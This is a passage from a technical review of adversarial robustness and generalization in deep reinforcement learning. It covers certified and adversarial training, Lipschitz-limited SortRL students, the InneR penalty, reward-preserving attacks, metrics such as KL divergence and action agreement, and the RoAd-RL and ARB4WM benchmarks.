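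Korkmaz's better evidence comes from varying the strength of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Over a wide range of settings, the ordinary agents lost less performance than the adversarially trained ones. For example, brightness shifts (β) between 3.1 and 20 made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but barely affected the ordinary agent. If β is in grey levels, the smallest of these shifts brightens the image by little more than 1 per cent.

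Defenders of certified training can reply that a certificate covers only the epsilon-ball it was computed for. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) states that changes in an image's content that leave the ball are outside its own defence's threat model. For SA-DDQN the limit is 1/255, or one grey level, so even a brightness change of 3.1 is outside it. A rotation of 1.4 degrees moves the corners of an 84 × 84 image by only about 1.5 pixels, but it can change a pixel at the edge of a white object on a black background by 255 grey levels.

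The reply shows that the certificates are still valid, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary agent, which had no certificate, performed better on the brighter image. If that result is typical, training against perturbations within the ball made the agent perform worse just outside it.

### Where the remaining sensitivity lies

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training shifts an agent's sensitivity from high to low spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image, as a gradual change in lighting does, and high-frequency patterns vary from one pixel to the next. Attacks on ordinary agents mostly add high-frequency patterns, so training against these attacks may make an agent less sensitive to fine detail but leave it vulnerable to broader changes.

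The main evidence comes from *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021). Korkmaz computed Carlini–Wagner perturbations smaller than one grey level for ordinary and SA-DDQN agents in three Atari games, then measured the perturbations' energy at each frequency. The perturbations for the SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ordinary agents. Korkmaz concludes that the SA-DDQN agents "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency changes.

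The caution is justified, because the shape of the smallest perturbation that flips an agent's action depends only on the agent's relative sensitivity to different patterns. Suppose a high-frequency pattern of unit size changes an ordinary agent's margin by 10, and a low-frequency one changes it by 3. The smallest perturbation follows the gradient, so low frequencies make up 9/109 of its energy, or 8 per cent. If adversarial training lowers the two sensitivities to 1 and 2, the low-frequency share rises to 4/5, or 80 per cent, although the agent is now less sensitive to both patterns. A direct test, such as the one with brightness, is therefore needed to show that an agent has become more fragile.

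The results for blur and compression are also inconclusive. Both remove fine detail, so an agent that relies less on high frequencies should cope better with both. In Bank Heist, SA-DDQN withstood blur but lost 96 per cent of its score under compression.

These tiny perturbations are consistent with the certificates, because some frames have no certificate. In tests by Nie and colleagues, an agent trained with SA-Reg had certificates for 98 per cent of its actions in Bank Heist but only 60 per cent in Road Runner.

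Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how far the value of the agent's chosen action fell. In Road Runner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to a part of the screen that it can never visit, while the adversarially trained agent was most sensitive to a column of pixels elsewhere. To measure how widely the sensitivity was spread, Korkmaz divided the sum of the pixels' effects by the square root of the sum of their squares. If n pixels have equal effects and the rest have none, this ratio is √n. With adversarial training, the ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95 in Pong, equivalent to a drop from about 2,500 equally important pixels to four. In Bank Heist, it fell from 38.4 to 4.9, or from about 1,500 pixels to 24. An agent that depends on fewer pixels is not necessarily robust, because a shift or rotation can change those pixels.

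*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) complicates the frequency explanation. It identifies the direction in which an agent is most sensitive across many states. For adversarially trained agents, this direction was spread more evenly across frequencies rather than just shifted to lower ones. In Road Runner and Freeway, these agents' sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next. An agent may therefore be very stable in most frames but react strongly to a small change in a few.

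### How far the finding extends

All of this evidence comes from one researcher's experiments with value-based agents on Atari, and the comparison by type of change covers only two games. Nie and colleagues cite the warning, but their main experiments test attacks, not changes in brightness or rotation.

Atari also has no held-out levels. Korkmaz calls the result a failure of generalization because *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) treats any test with altered observations as a test of generalization. The best evidence here on actual held-out levels is the comparison between PPO and Radial, which shows no harm in CoinRun and a drop in Jumper from 4.22 to 3.85 that could be due to chance.

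Training on perturbed images does not always make other image changes more harmful. When Fan and colleagues trained student policies on images with random noise, the policies performed much better with new colours. Training on random noise may have different side effects from training on worst-case perturbations, but the experiments also differ in tasks, networks and learning methods.

### Limiting how quickly the output can change

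An alternative to training on particular perturbations is to design a Lipschitz-limited network, whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. In SortRL, if no input value changes by more than ε, no action's score changes by more than ε. Each unit adds a constant to every input, takes the absolute values, sorts them by size and computes a weighted sum with fixed positive weights that add up to at most 1. None of these steps can enlarge the largest difference between two inputs.

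The best action's score can therefore fall by at most ε while the runner-up's rises by at most ε, so the action cannot change if

m > 2ε,

where m is the margin between them. This guarantee costs almost nothing to check, because m comes straight from the network's output. It also avoids the flaw in defensive distillation, because the limit fixes the scale of the scores and a wider margin really does make the action harder to flip.

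SortRL's layers need a form of normalization that does not work well while an RL agent's data keep changing, so Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary DQN or PPO teacher. They record 100,000 states from its games, with the action it took in each, and a SortRL student learns to copy these actions. A second loss widens the margin wherever the student already agrees with the teacher, until the margin reaches a chosen threshold. The weight on copying falls during training, so the student first learns to play and then becomes more robust.

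In Road Runner, SortRL scored 43,697 on clean frames and 40,905 under PGD with ε = 5/255. Under the same attack, the score of a DQN agent with the Radial penalty fell from 44,495 to 23,820, and the score of a DQN agent with SA-Reg fell from 45,870 to 3,350. In Bank Heist, SortRL's score fell only from 1,324 to 1,318.

This robustness reduced performance little on Atari, probably because frames that call for different actions usually differ clearly in at least one pixel. Suppose two states need different actions, and in each the network must score the right action at least 2ε above the other. The difference between the two scores must then change by at least 4ε from one state to the other. It can change by at most twice the distance between the states, so they must be at least 2ε apart. For ε = 5/255, some pixel must differ by at least ten grey levels, and a bright object moving across a dark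 background changes pixels by at least that much.

In control tasks, similar states more often need different actions. In MountainCar, a good policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, so the best action reverses as the velocity passes through zero. A Lipschitz-limited network can still switch actions there, because it takes the action with the highest score. But its margin must be small on both sides of the switch, and training to widen the margin may move the switch to the wrong place. SortRL lost some clean return in MountainCar and LunarLander. Nie and colleagues suggest this may be because the robustness loss limits what the network can express.

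The limit is more restrictive if the output is the action, such as the force of a motor. In the Reacher task of Weltevrede and colleagues, the teacher's output jumps from −2 to 2. If a student's output can't change more than its input does, the student can copy that jump only if some coordinate of the observation also changes by at least 4.

Choosing actions for the worst case can cause a similar problem. Venkatesh and colleagues tested an agent that tracks all the states it might be in and takes the action whose worst value across them is highest. On a 5 × 5 grid where an attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell, this rule improved the return under attack. With no attacker, the agent's average return was −687, compared with 7.35 for ordinary Q-learning. About 70 per cent of its episodes reached the 1,000-step limit, because the agent was usually still considering three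 or four cells, some of them next to a bomb. When it instead took the action with the highest value in the observed cell, its median return was 7.09, so the cautious rule, rather than the learned values, caused most of the loss. On a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift the apparent position by only half a step, the cautious rule lowered the return without an attacker only slightly, from 4.08 to 3.67.

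### Responding consistently instead of weakly

Most penalties on sensitivity weaken a policy's response to every input change, including those that matter. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a penalty, InneR, that encourages the policy to ignore the same changes in similar situations, without penalizing the strength of its response.

Let J(s) be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each action value responds to each input in state s. Two common penalties shrink this matrix in every state separately, either through the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius penalty) or through the sum of its singular values (the nuclear penalty). InneR first groups states in which the policy responds to similar inputs, then averages JᵀJ over each group. If there are k action values, it penalizes the share of the average that lies outside the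 k strongest directions:

penalty = (λₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the average, in descending order.

For example, suppose a policy has one action value and two inputs, of which only the first matters. Its derivatives are (1, 0.3) in one state and (1, −0.3) in another. The average of JᵀJ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. Halving all the derivatives would leave the penalty unchanged, but removing the response to the second input would reduce it to zero. The penalty would also be zero if the derivatives were (1, 0.3) in both states, even though the policy would still respond to the irrelevant input. InneR therefore does not remove a shortcut that the policy uses the same way in every state.

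In one simulation, a network learned from demonstrations to steer a point towards one of two goals. The irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct goal in training and none in testing. On average, the point ended 7.0 units from the goal with plain behaviour cloning and 3.2 units away with InneR. Both standard penalties did worse than plain cloning. In a simulated drone landing task with a similar shift, InneR raised the success rate from 77.0 to 88.4 per cent, and the standard penalties again did worse than cloning.

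Christie and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to close a coffee maker, stack two cubes and push a pot. The table gives average success rates for the three tasks, with and without three pieces of fruit as distractions.

| Training method | No fruit | Three pieces of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73.3% | 18.3% |
| Nuclear penalty | 25.0% | about 18% |
| InneR | 75.0% | 56.7% |

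The robot's responses in the coffee-maker task explain the difference. The nuclear penalty reduced the robot's response to movement of the fruit by 69 per cent and to movement of the coffee maker by 71 per cent, so the robot became less sensitive to both objects but no better at telling which one mattered. InneR reduced the response to the fruit by 19 per cent and to the coffee maker by only 6 per cent.

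The nuclear penalty did help against sensor noise. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre to the measured positions in this task, the robot succeeded in four of ten trials with the penalty, two with plain cloning and five with InneR. With 1.5 millimetres of noise, it succeeded in three, one and four. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that lower sensitivity can protect a policy from noise while making it worse at the task.

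The experiments used lists of measurements rather than images as observations, and did not include attacks. InneR also made training 5 to 6.5 times slower, which would be a serious obstacle for image-based agents, and the computation it requires grows with the number of inputs.

### Adjusting the strength of the attack

Some of the harm from adversarial training may come from using the same attack strength in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover from a badly distorted observation. On the bridge, the same distortion makes it fall every time, so it gets no reward from which to learn a better response. But an attack weak enough to let it cross the bridge teaches it almost nothing elsewhere.

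Their method limits the attack in each state by the return that the agent could still achieve:

Q_attacked ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

Q_clean is the best achievable return without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable return under the strongest permitted attack. If Q_clean is 10, Q_worst is 2 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 6.8 under the attack. The best achievable returns are unknown in a large task, so the method estimates them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. A separate network predicts this copy's return for 40 attack strengths, and the method finds the greatest strength that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually from below that value, so that the agent faces a range of attacks.

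Schott and colleagues used this method to continue training an agent that already controlled the HalfCheetah robot. Agents trained with one fixed attack strength withstood attacks of that strength, but their robustness did not carry over well to much weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained with random strengths were robust over a wider range. The agent with α = 0.6 did better still at every strength tested, and had a higher return without an attack.

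The specialists' failure resembles that of Korkmaz's certified agents, which also did badly when changes were larger than those in training. But Schott and colleagues used only three random seeds per setting and tested only attacks on observations. They suggest that their method could improve generalization to new environments, but testing this would require held-out levels or natural image changes.

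## How the robustness of distilled policies is measured

Studies of distilled policies rarely use the same measure of robustness, which makes their results hard to compare. Some measure how a perturbation changes single decisions, and others measure how it changes the reward from whole episodes. A student can look more robust than its teacher by one measure and less robust by another.

| Measure | What it reports | What it leaves out | Distillation studies that used it |
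|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Share of frames where the preferred action stays the same | How much a changed action costs | Lyle and colleagues |
| KL divergence or L1 distance | How far the action probabilities move | Whether the preferred action changes | Xie and colleagues (KL) |
| Consistency on blended frames | Share of blends where the action fits one of the two originals | Changes that occur in practice | Lyle and colleagues |
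| Return under noise or natural changes | Reward over whole episodes | The worst case | Fan and colleagues; Ko and Ok |
| Return under attack | Reward over whole episodes | Attacks that nobody tried | Fischer and colleagues; Qu and colleagues; Nie and colleagues |
| Certified action rate or size | Where no permitted perturbation can change the action | Reward | Fischer and colleagues (size); Nie and colleagues (rate) |
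| Greedy worst-case return | Reward if every action without a certificate goes badly | Harm that appears only later | Mainly a test for agents with penalties such as Radial |

### Comparing single decisions

Action agreement counts every change of action equally. If a DQN agent estimates the values of its two best actions as 2.01 and 2.00, switching between them barely lowers the expected return, but if the values are 5 and 0, the switch may lose the game. Weighting each change by the difference in value would correct for this, as long as the value estimates are accurate.

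Duplicate actions can also distort the result. Keshari copied 400 states from each of eight Procgen games, tried all 15 actions from each state, compared what happened over five steps, and found only 4 to 11 distinct actions per game. In Miner, for example, three actions all move the character left. A policy that rates these three about equally may switch between them on many perturbed frames without changing how the game plays out. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before comparing them avoids this problem.

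Distances between action distributions depend on the probability of every action, including those the policy rarely chooses. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance.

Blended frames test whether a network responds sensibly to inputs between two familiar images, but a blend overlays two game screens and often has no right action. Chance agreement can also be high. In Pong, which has six actions, a random choice matches one of two different actions a third of the time.

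### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose two policies must choose between jumping, which earns 10, and running, which earns nothing. The same perturbation changes their action probabilities as follows.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of jumping | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.49 |
| KL divergence | 0.226 | 0.0008 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Preferred action | jump → jump | jump → run |
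| Average reward if the agent samples its action | 9.0 → 6.0 | 5.1 → 4.9 |
| Reward if it takes its preferred action | 10 → 10 | 10 → 0 |

Policy A is about 280 times less stable than policy B when measured by KL divergence, but when measured by action agreement, policy A is perfectly stable and policy B is not. Which policy loses more reward depends on how the agent chooses actions. Policy A loses 3 points and policy B loses 0.2 if the agent samples from its action probabilities, but policy A loses nothing and policy B loses all of its reward if the agent always takes its most probable action.

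### Why distillation makes this confusion likely

Distillation can change how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities without making its choice of action more stable under perturbation. Suppose a teacher chooses between two actions, and its pre-softmax score for jumping is 4 higher than the other action's on the clean frame and 4 lower on the perturbed one. Its probability of jumping falls from 0.982 to 0.018, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 3.86. If a student has learned the same scores divided by ten, its probability of jumping falls from 0.599 to 0.401, and the KL divergence is only 0.079. The student is 49 times more robust by this measure, even though the same perturbation also flips its preferred action.

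An entropy bonus, a high softmax temperature or too little training can flatten a student's action probabilities, as can averaging an ensemble whose members disagree. Behaviour cloning usually sharpens them. If a cloned student gives one of two actions a probability of 0.99995 and a perturbation swaps the two probabilities, the KL divergence is 9.9. A cloned student could therefore change its action less often than its teacher and still have a higher average KL divergence.

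The robustness results for mutual distillation may be partly due to this effect. Xie and colleagues write that learning from peers makes classifiers less certain, which they see as a reason for better generalization. The May 2025 version of their paper measures robustness to random filters by average KL divergence in seven games. Mutual distillation lowered the divergence in all seven, for example from 8.19 to 0.32 in BossFight and from 12.44 to 2.08 in Miner.

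With 15 actions, a policy that is certain on the clean frame and uniformly random on the filtered one has a KL divergence of ln 15 (2.71). All seven scores for mutual distillation are below that, so even agents that acted at random on filtered frames could have achieved them. A KL divergence of 8.19 is possible only if one of the two distributions gives some action a probability below 0.0003. The PPO agents must therefore have been extremely confident on some frames, and some of the improvement may be a loss of confidence.

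A simple control is to adjust the student's softmax temperature until its average entropy on clean frames matches the teacher's. This leaves its preferred actions unchanged, and any remaining difference in KL divergence has a cause other than average entropy. One can also search for the smallest perturbation of each frame that flips the preferred action, since the size of that perturbation does not depend on the scale of the scores.

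A student has trained on its teacher's frames, so a test on those frames alone may favour the student. A fairer test would use equal numbers of frames from the student's games and the teacher's.

### Why stable actions do not guarantee a stable return

One changed action can alter the rest of an episode. Suppose an agent reaches a junction at step 10 of a 200-step episode, and the wrong turn leads to a dead end. A perturbation that changes only this action leaves action agreement at 99.5 per cent but reduces the return to zero. In Pong, an agent may change half of its actions without reducing its return, if each new action has the same effect as the one it replaces.

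Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *ARB4WM* how much an attack's effect depends on which frames it perturbs. They attacked agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of how their environment changes and keep a running memory of what they have seen. On four simulated control tasks, one of these agents, R2-Dreamer, averaged 0.52 of the maximum return when five kinds of attack perturbed every frame. It averaged 0.71 when they perturbed only the first half of each episode, 0.78 when they perturbed only the second half, and 0.93 when they perturbed every fourth frame.

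The two half-episode attacks changed the same number of frames, so the early changes did more harm per frame. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory. The robot's physical state may also contribute, because a robot that has fallen over stays down for a while after the attack ends. This would also affect a student without memory.

A certificate avoids the problem of timing only if it covers every step. In a deterministic game, if no permitted perturbation can change the first action, the second state is the same as without an attack. If the same is true of every later action, the whole episode is unchanged. But if only 99 per cent of 1,000 steps are certified, ten actions could still change, and after the first change the agent may enter states that the experimenter never checked.

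An experimenter could turn certificates into a minimum return by searching all possible episodes. At each step, the experimenter uses guaranteed limits on the network's outputs to list every action that a perturbation might cause, and follows each one. In a deterministic game, the lowest return found is a guaranteed lower limit, but the number of paths can be enormous. If 32 steps each allow two actions, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, paths.

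Greedy worst-case return follows only one of these paths, taking at each step the possible action that the agent values least. This is fast, but it can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent values turning left at 5 and turning right at 6, but the right-hand path later crosses a ledge where another perturbation can make the agent fall. The greedy calculation turns left and gives a return of 5, although the worst possible return is 0.

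Greedy worst-case return can also be far too pessimistic, because the calculated bounds may allow actions that no real perturbation can cause. In Pong, an ordinary A3C agent kept its full score of 21 under a PGD attack limited to one grey level. None of its actions were certified for perturbations of that size, so its greedy worst-case return was −21. A plain student and its teacher would probably both score close to the minimum on this measure, even if one were much harder to attack. Certificates are therefore better suited to networks whose training or design keeps the calculated bounds tight.

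### The action rule and the random floor

Any test that measures return needs a rule for choosing actions. Keshari trained PPO on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, with six agents per game. Each agent then played the same held-out levels twice, once sampling from its action probabilities and once always taking its most probable action. The table compares the results with the random floor, the return from random play.

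The last column of the table gives results for a stricter reference point, a policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained without screen input. They used a different test procedure, so small differences from the other columns mean little.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Preferred actions | Trained without the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 5 |
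| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −1.5 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 2.5 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times the random floor when they sampled actions, but fell below it when they always took their preferred action. This is probably because an agent can get stuck repeating a mistake, and random choices eventually free it. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, taking the preferred action worked better.

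The rule for choosing actions also affects the generalization gap. In Miner, the gap was 1.55 with sampled actions and 0.61 with preferred ones. Preferred actions also gave the lower return on the training levels, only 1.21, which is about the same as random play. In Heist, training for 25 million steps with more parallel copies of the game raised the return with sampled actions to 6.94 on the training levels, well above the floor of 3.54. The return on held-out levels was still 3.00, no better than chance.

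An agent that is stuck can look robust because it has little reward left to lose. Noise might even improve its score by breaking the loop. Comparing returns before and after a perturbation therefore works better after subtracting the floor F:

retained skill = (R_perturbed − F) / (R_clean − F).

If an attack reduces the sampled return in Miner from 5.93 to 1.17, the agent keeps 20 per cent of its return but none of its skill. In Heist, the agent has no measurable skill on held-out levels even before an attack, so its robustness is meaningless. The policy that never saw the screen would be an even stricter floor. Observation perturbations cannot affect that policy, so a student needs to beat it to show that its own robustness is meaningful.

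These agents were weak, partly because they had far less training than the usual 25 million steps. The choice between the two rules should matter less for policies that strongly favour one action. But distillation can change how strongly a policy favours one action, so a student may gain or lose from a particular rule for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Keshari also checked the code behind 12 Procgen projects. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all 11 sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, though in nine the test code does not explicitly choose sampling. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. These practices do not make the published results wrong, since those projects measure training and held-out returns in the same way. But a student's score when it always takes its preferred action is not directly comparable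 with a teacher's published score from sampled actions.

The choice of test levels can also change a conclusion. Procgen draws these levels at random unless the experimenter sets a seed. When Keshari compared two network designs in Heist, the p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws. A teacher and its student should therefore play the same test levels.

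### Attacks adapted to the policy

An attack is a fair test of a network only if the attacker has adapted it to that network. A gradient attack such as PGD must use the student's own gradients. If the student's software blurs or compresses the image first, the attack must account for that step too. In tests of ARB4WM agents, compression and median filtering recovered part of the return lost to the attack, but much less once Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to these defences.

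The student's gradients can be misleading, as they were in defensive distillation. One can check for this by computing perturbations on the teacher and applying them to the student. If these do more damage than perturbations computed on the student, tests that rely on the student's gradients probably overstate its robustness. Perturbations often transfer well between agents. On one robot task, perturbations computed on one Dreamer-type agent left three others with about a quarter of the maximum return, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes.

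Measured robustness also depends on the attack settings. Fischer and colleagues, like both 2026 benchmarks, set the step size to the permitted change ε divided by the number of PGD steps. With ten steps, a pixel reaches its limit only if every step pushes it in the same direction. If three of the ten push the other way, the pixel moves by only 0.4ε. Larger steps and several random starting points would make the attack stronger.

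Tests with learned adversaries should include more than one kind of adversary. On the Walker2d robot, the RaC-Mono agent of Andam and colleagues scored 3,108 against the strongest attacker from one family, 2,667 against the strongest from another, and 1,603 against the strongest from a third. Testing against only the first family would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return by almost a factor of two.

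Such tests take a lot of computation. For a single agent on a single robot, training and running all 2,328 attackers took 1,382 hours of processor time. Testing both a teacher and a student would take twice that, even with agents like these, which were small networks that did not process images. Earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The teacher and student should face equally thorough attacks, however many attackers are used. An attacker tuned on the teacher and then reused on the student would make the student look more robust than it is.

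Choosing the most damaging attacker also biases the measured return downward. If 2,328 attackers were all equally strong, the lowest average return would fall about 3.5 standard errors below the true average by chance alone. Running the chosen attacker again on new episodes removes this bias.

Lyle et al. tested students distilled without added defences, but only with random noise and blended frames. Fischer et al., Qu et al. and Nie et al. tested students against adversarial attacks, but those students had added defences, so the results do not show that distillation alone makes a policy robust.

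### Two benchmarks from 2026

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library that lets researchers combine any policy with an attack, a defence and a score. The defences alter the observation before it reaches the policy, so the policy needs no retraining. Mohan and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and SAC, another actor-critic method, on a simulated moon landing and a motorway driving task. They ran 600 episodes for each of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence.

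The main score is the average return over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss. In the landing task, SAC scored 0.59 under PGD. DQN scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. PGD's small steps may explain this, because FGSM always uses the full permitted change.

PPO's results show that a high score can be misleading. In the landing task, it scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, as if the attacks had helped. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not real robustness because the agent had hardly learned the task. In the driving task, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, whatever the defence. Some of those defences distort the observations so much that SAC lost most of its return, so the PPO agent most likely ignored its observations.

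Defences can also do more harm than attacks. For DQN in the landing task, a filter that clips unusual values lowered the score under FGSM from 0.79 to −0.45. In the driving task, attacks had no effect on SAC, but averaging its last three observations cut its score to about 0.54. A policy can therefore resist small attacks without resisting an ordinary delay or blur, possibly because the averaging changes the observation by more than the attacks were allowed to.

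ARB4WM covers four Dreamer-type agents and 20 simulated robot tasks with image observations. It attacks five different parts of the agent's computation:

- the action probabilities, by moving them away from their original values
- the entropy of the policy, by making the agent less decisive
- the value estimate, by making the situation look worse
- the memory, by moving it away from its original state
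- the internal model, by making its prediction disagree with the observation.

The value attack was the most damaging in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, and the entropy attack in 28. The attack on the action probabilities, which is closest to the usual test of a policy, was the most damaging in only 12. The critic does not choose the agent's actions during a test, so the value attack must work by changing features that the actor also uses.

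A student that has copied only a policy has no critic, so an experimenter would have to train one for this attack. The attacks on memory and the internal model apply only to agents that have these parts. RoAd-RL is easier to use with students because the library can test any policy that turns an observation into an action, and its gradient attacks also work with custom PyTorch networks.

ARB4WM's score should also be interpreted carefully because, on half of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues divide the return by a fixed maximum of 1,000 instead of the agent's own clean return. One agent averaged 943 without an attack and another averaged 859, so the second would get a lower score even if no attack harmed it. A student that plays slightly worse than its teacher would have the same disadvantage. Neither benchmark's experiments include distilled agents or compare training levels with held-out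 ones.

### A test of both properties on the same networks

A better experiment would measure robustness and generalization in the same pairs of teachers and students. It could work as follows.

1. Train several PPO teachers on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. Then distil each teacher into a new network, using only unaltered frames from the training levels.
2. Save students after different amounts of training, including one that has had as many updates as its teacher. Also save an earlier version of the teacher whose return on training levels matches the student's. These controls help to separate the effect of distillation from those of shorter training and lower skill.
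3. Adjust each student's softmax temperature to match its teacher's average entropy. Then measure action agreement, total variation distance and the smallest perturbation that flips the action, on the same frames for both networks.
4. Let each network play the same training and held-out levels without perturbation, with random noise, with natural image changes and under attack. Record the return with sampled and with preferred actions, and measure the random floor on both sets of levels.
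5. Attack teacher and student with equal effort, using PGD with several objectives, perturbations transferred from the other network, and learned adversaries. Select the attackers on one set of episodes and report their effect on another.

The next table shows how to read the results, using invented returns and a floor of 1.

| | Training levels | Held-out levels | Generalization gap | Held-out levels, attacked | Retained skill |
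|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| Student | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 50% |

This student would be better in both respects, but one pair of improvements would not show that the two are related. The experimenter would need to check whether the games with the largest gains in robustness also have the largest gains in generalization. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 with 16 games and 0.95 with four.

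The clean held-out return appears in both calculations, which could distort the correlation. If a student happens to do well in those episodes, its gap and its retained skill both look smaller, so chance alone can make generalization and robustness seem opposed. Using separate episodes for the two calculations avoids this.

The results would also help distinguish between explanations for distillation's benefits. If students rely less on irrelevant features, they should improve most on recoloured frames and new artwork, but not necessarily on new layouts. If their main advantage is a wider margin between actions, they should withstand noise better without earning more reward on held-out levels. If memorization causes both poor robustness and poor generalization, students should improve most on their teachers in both respects when the teachers have the highest update rank.
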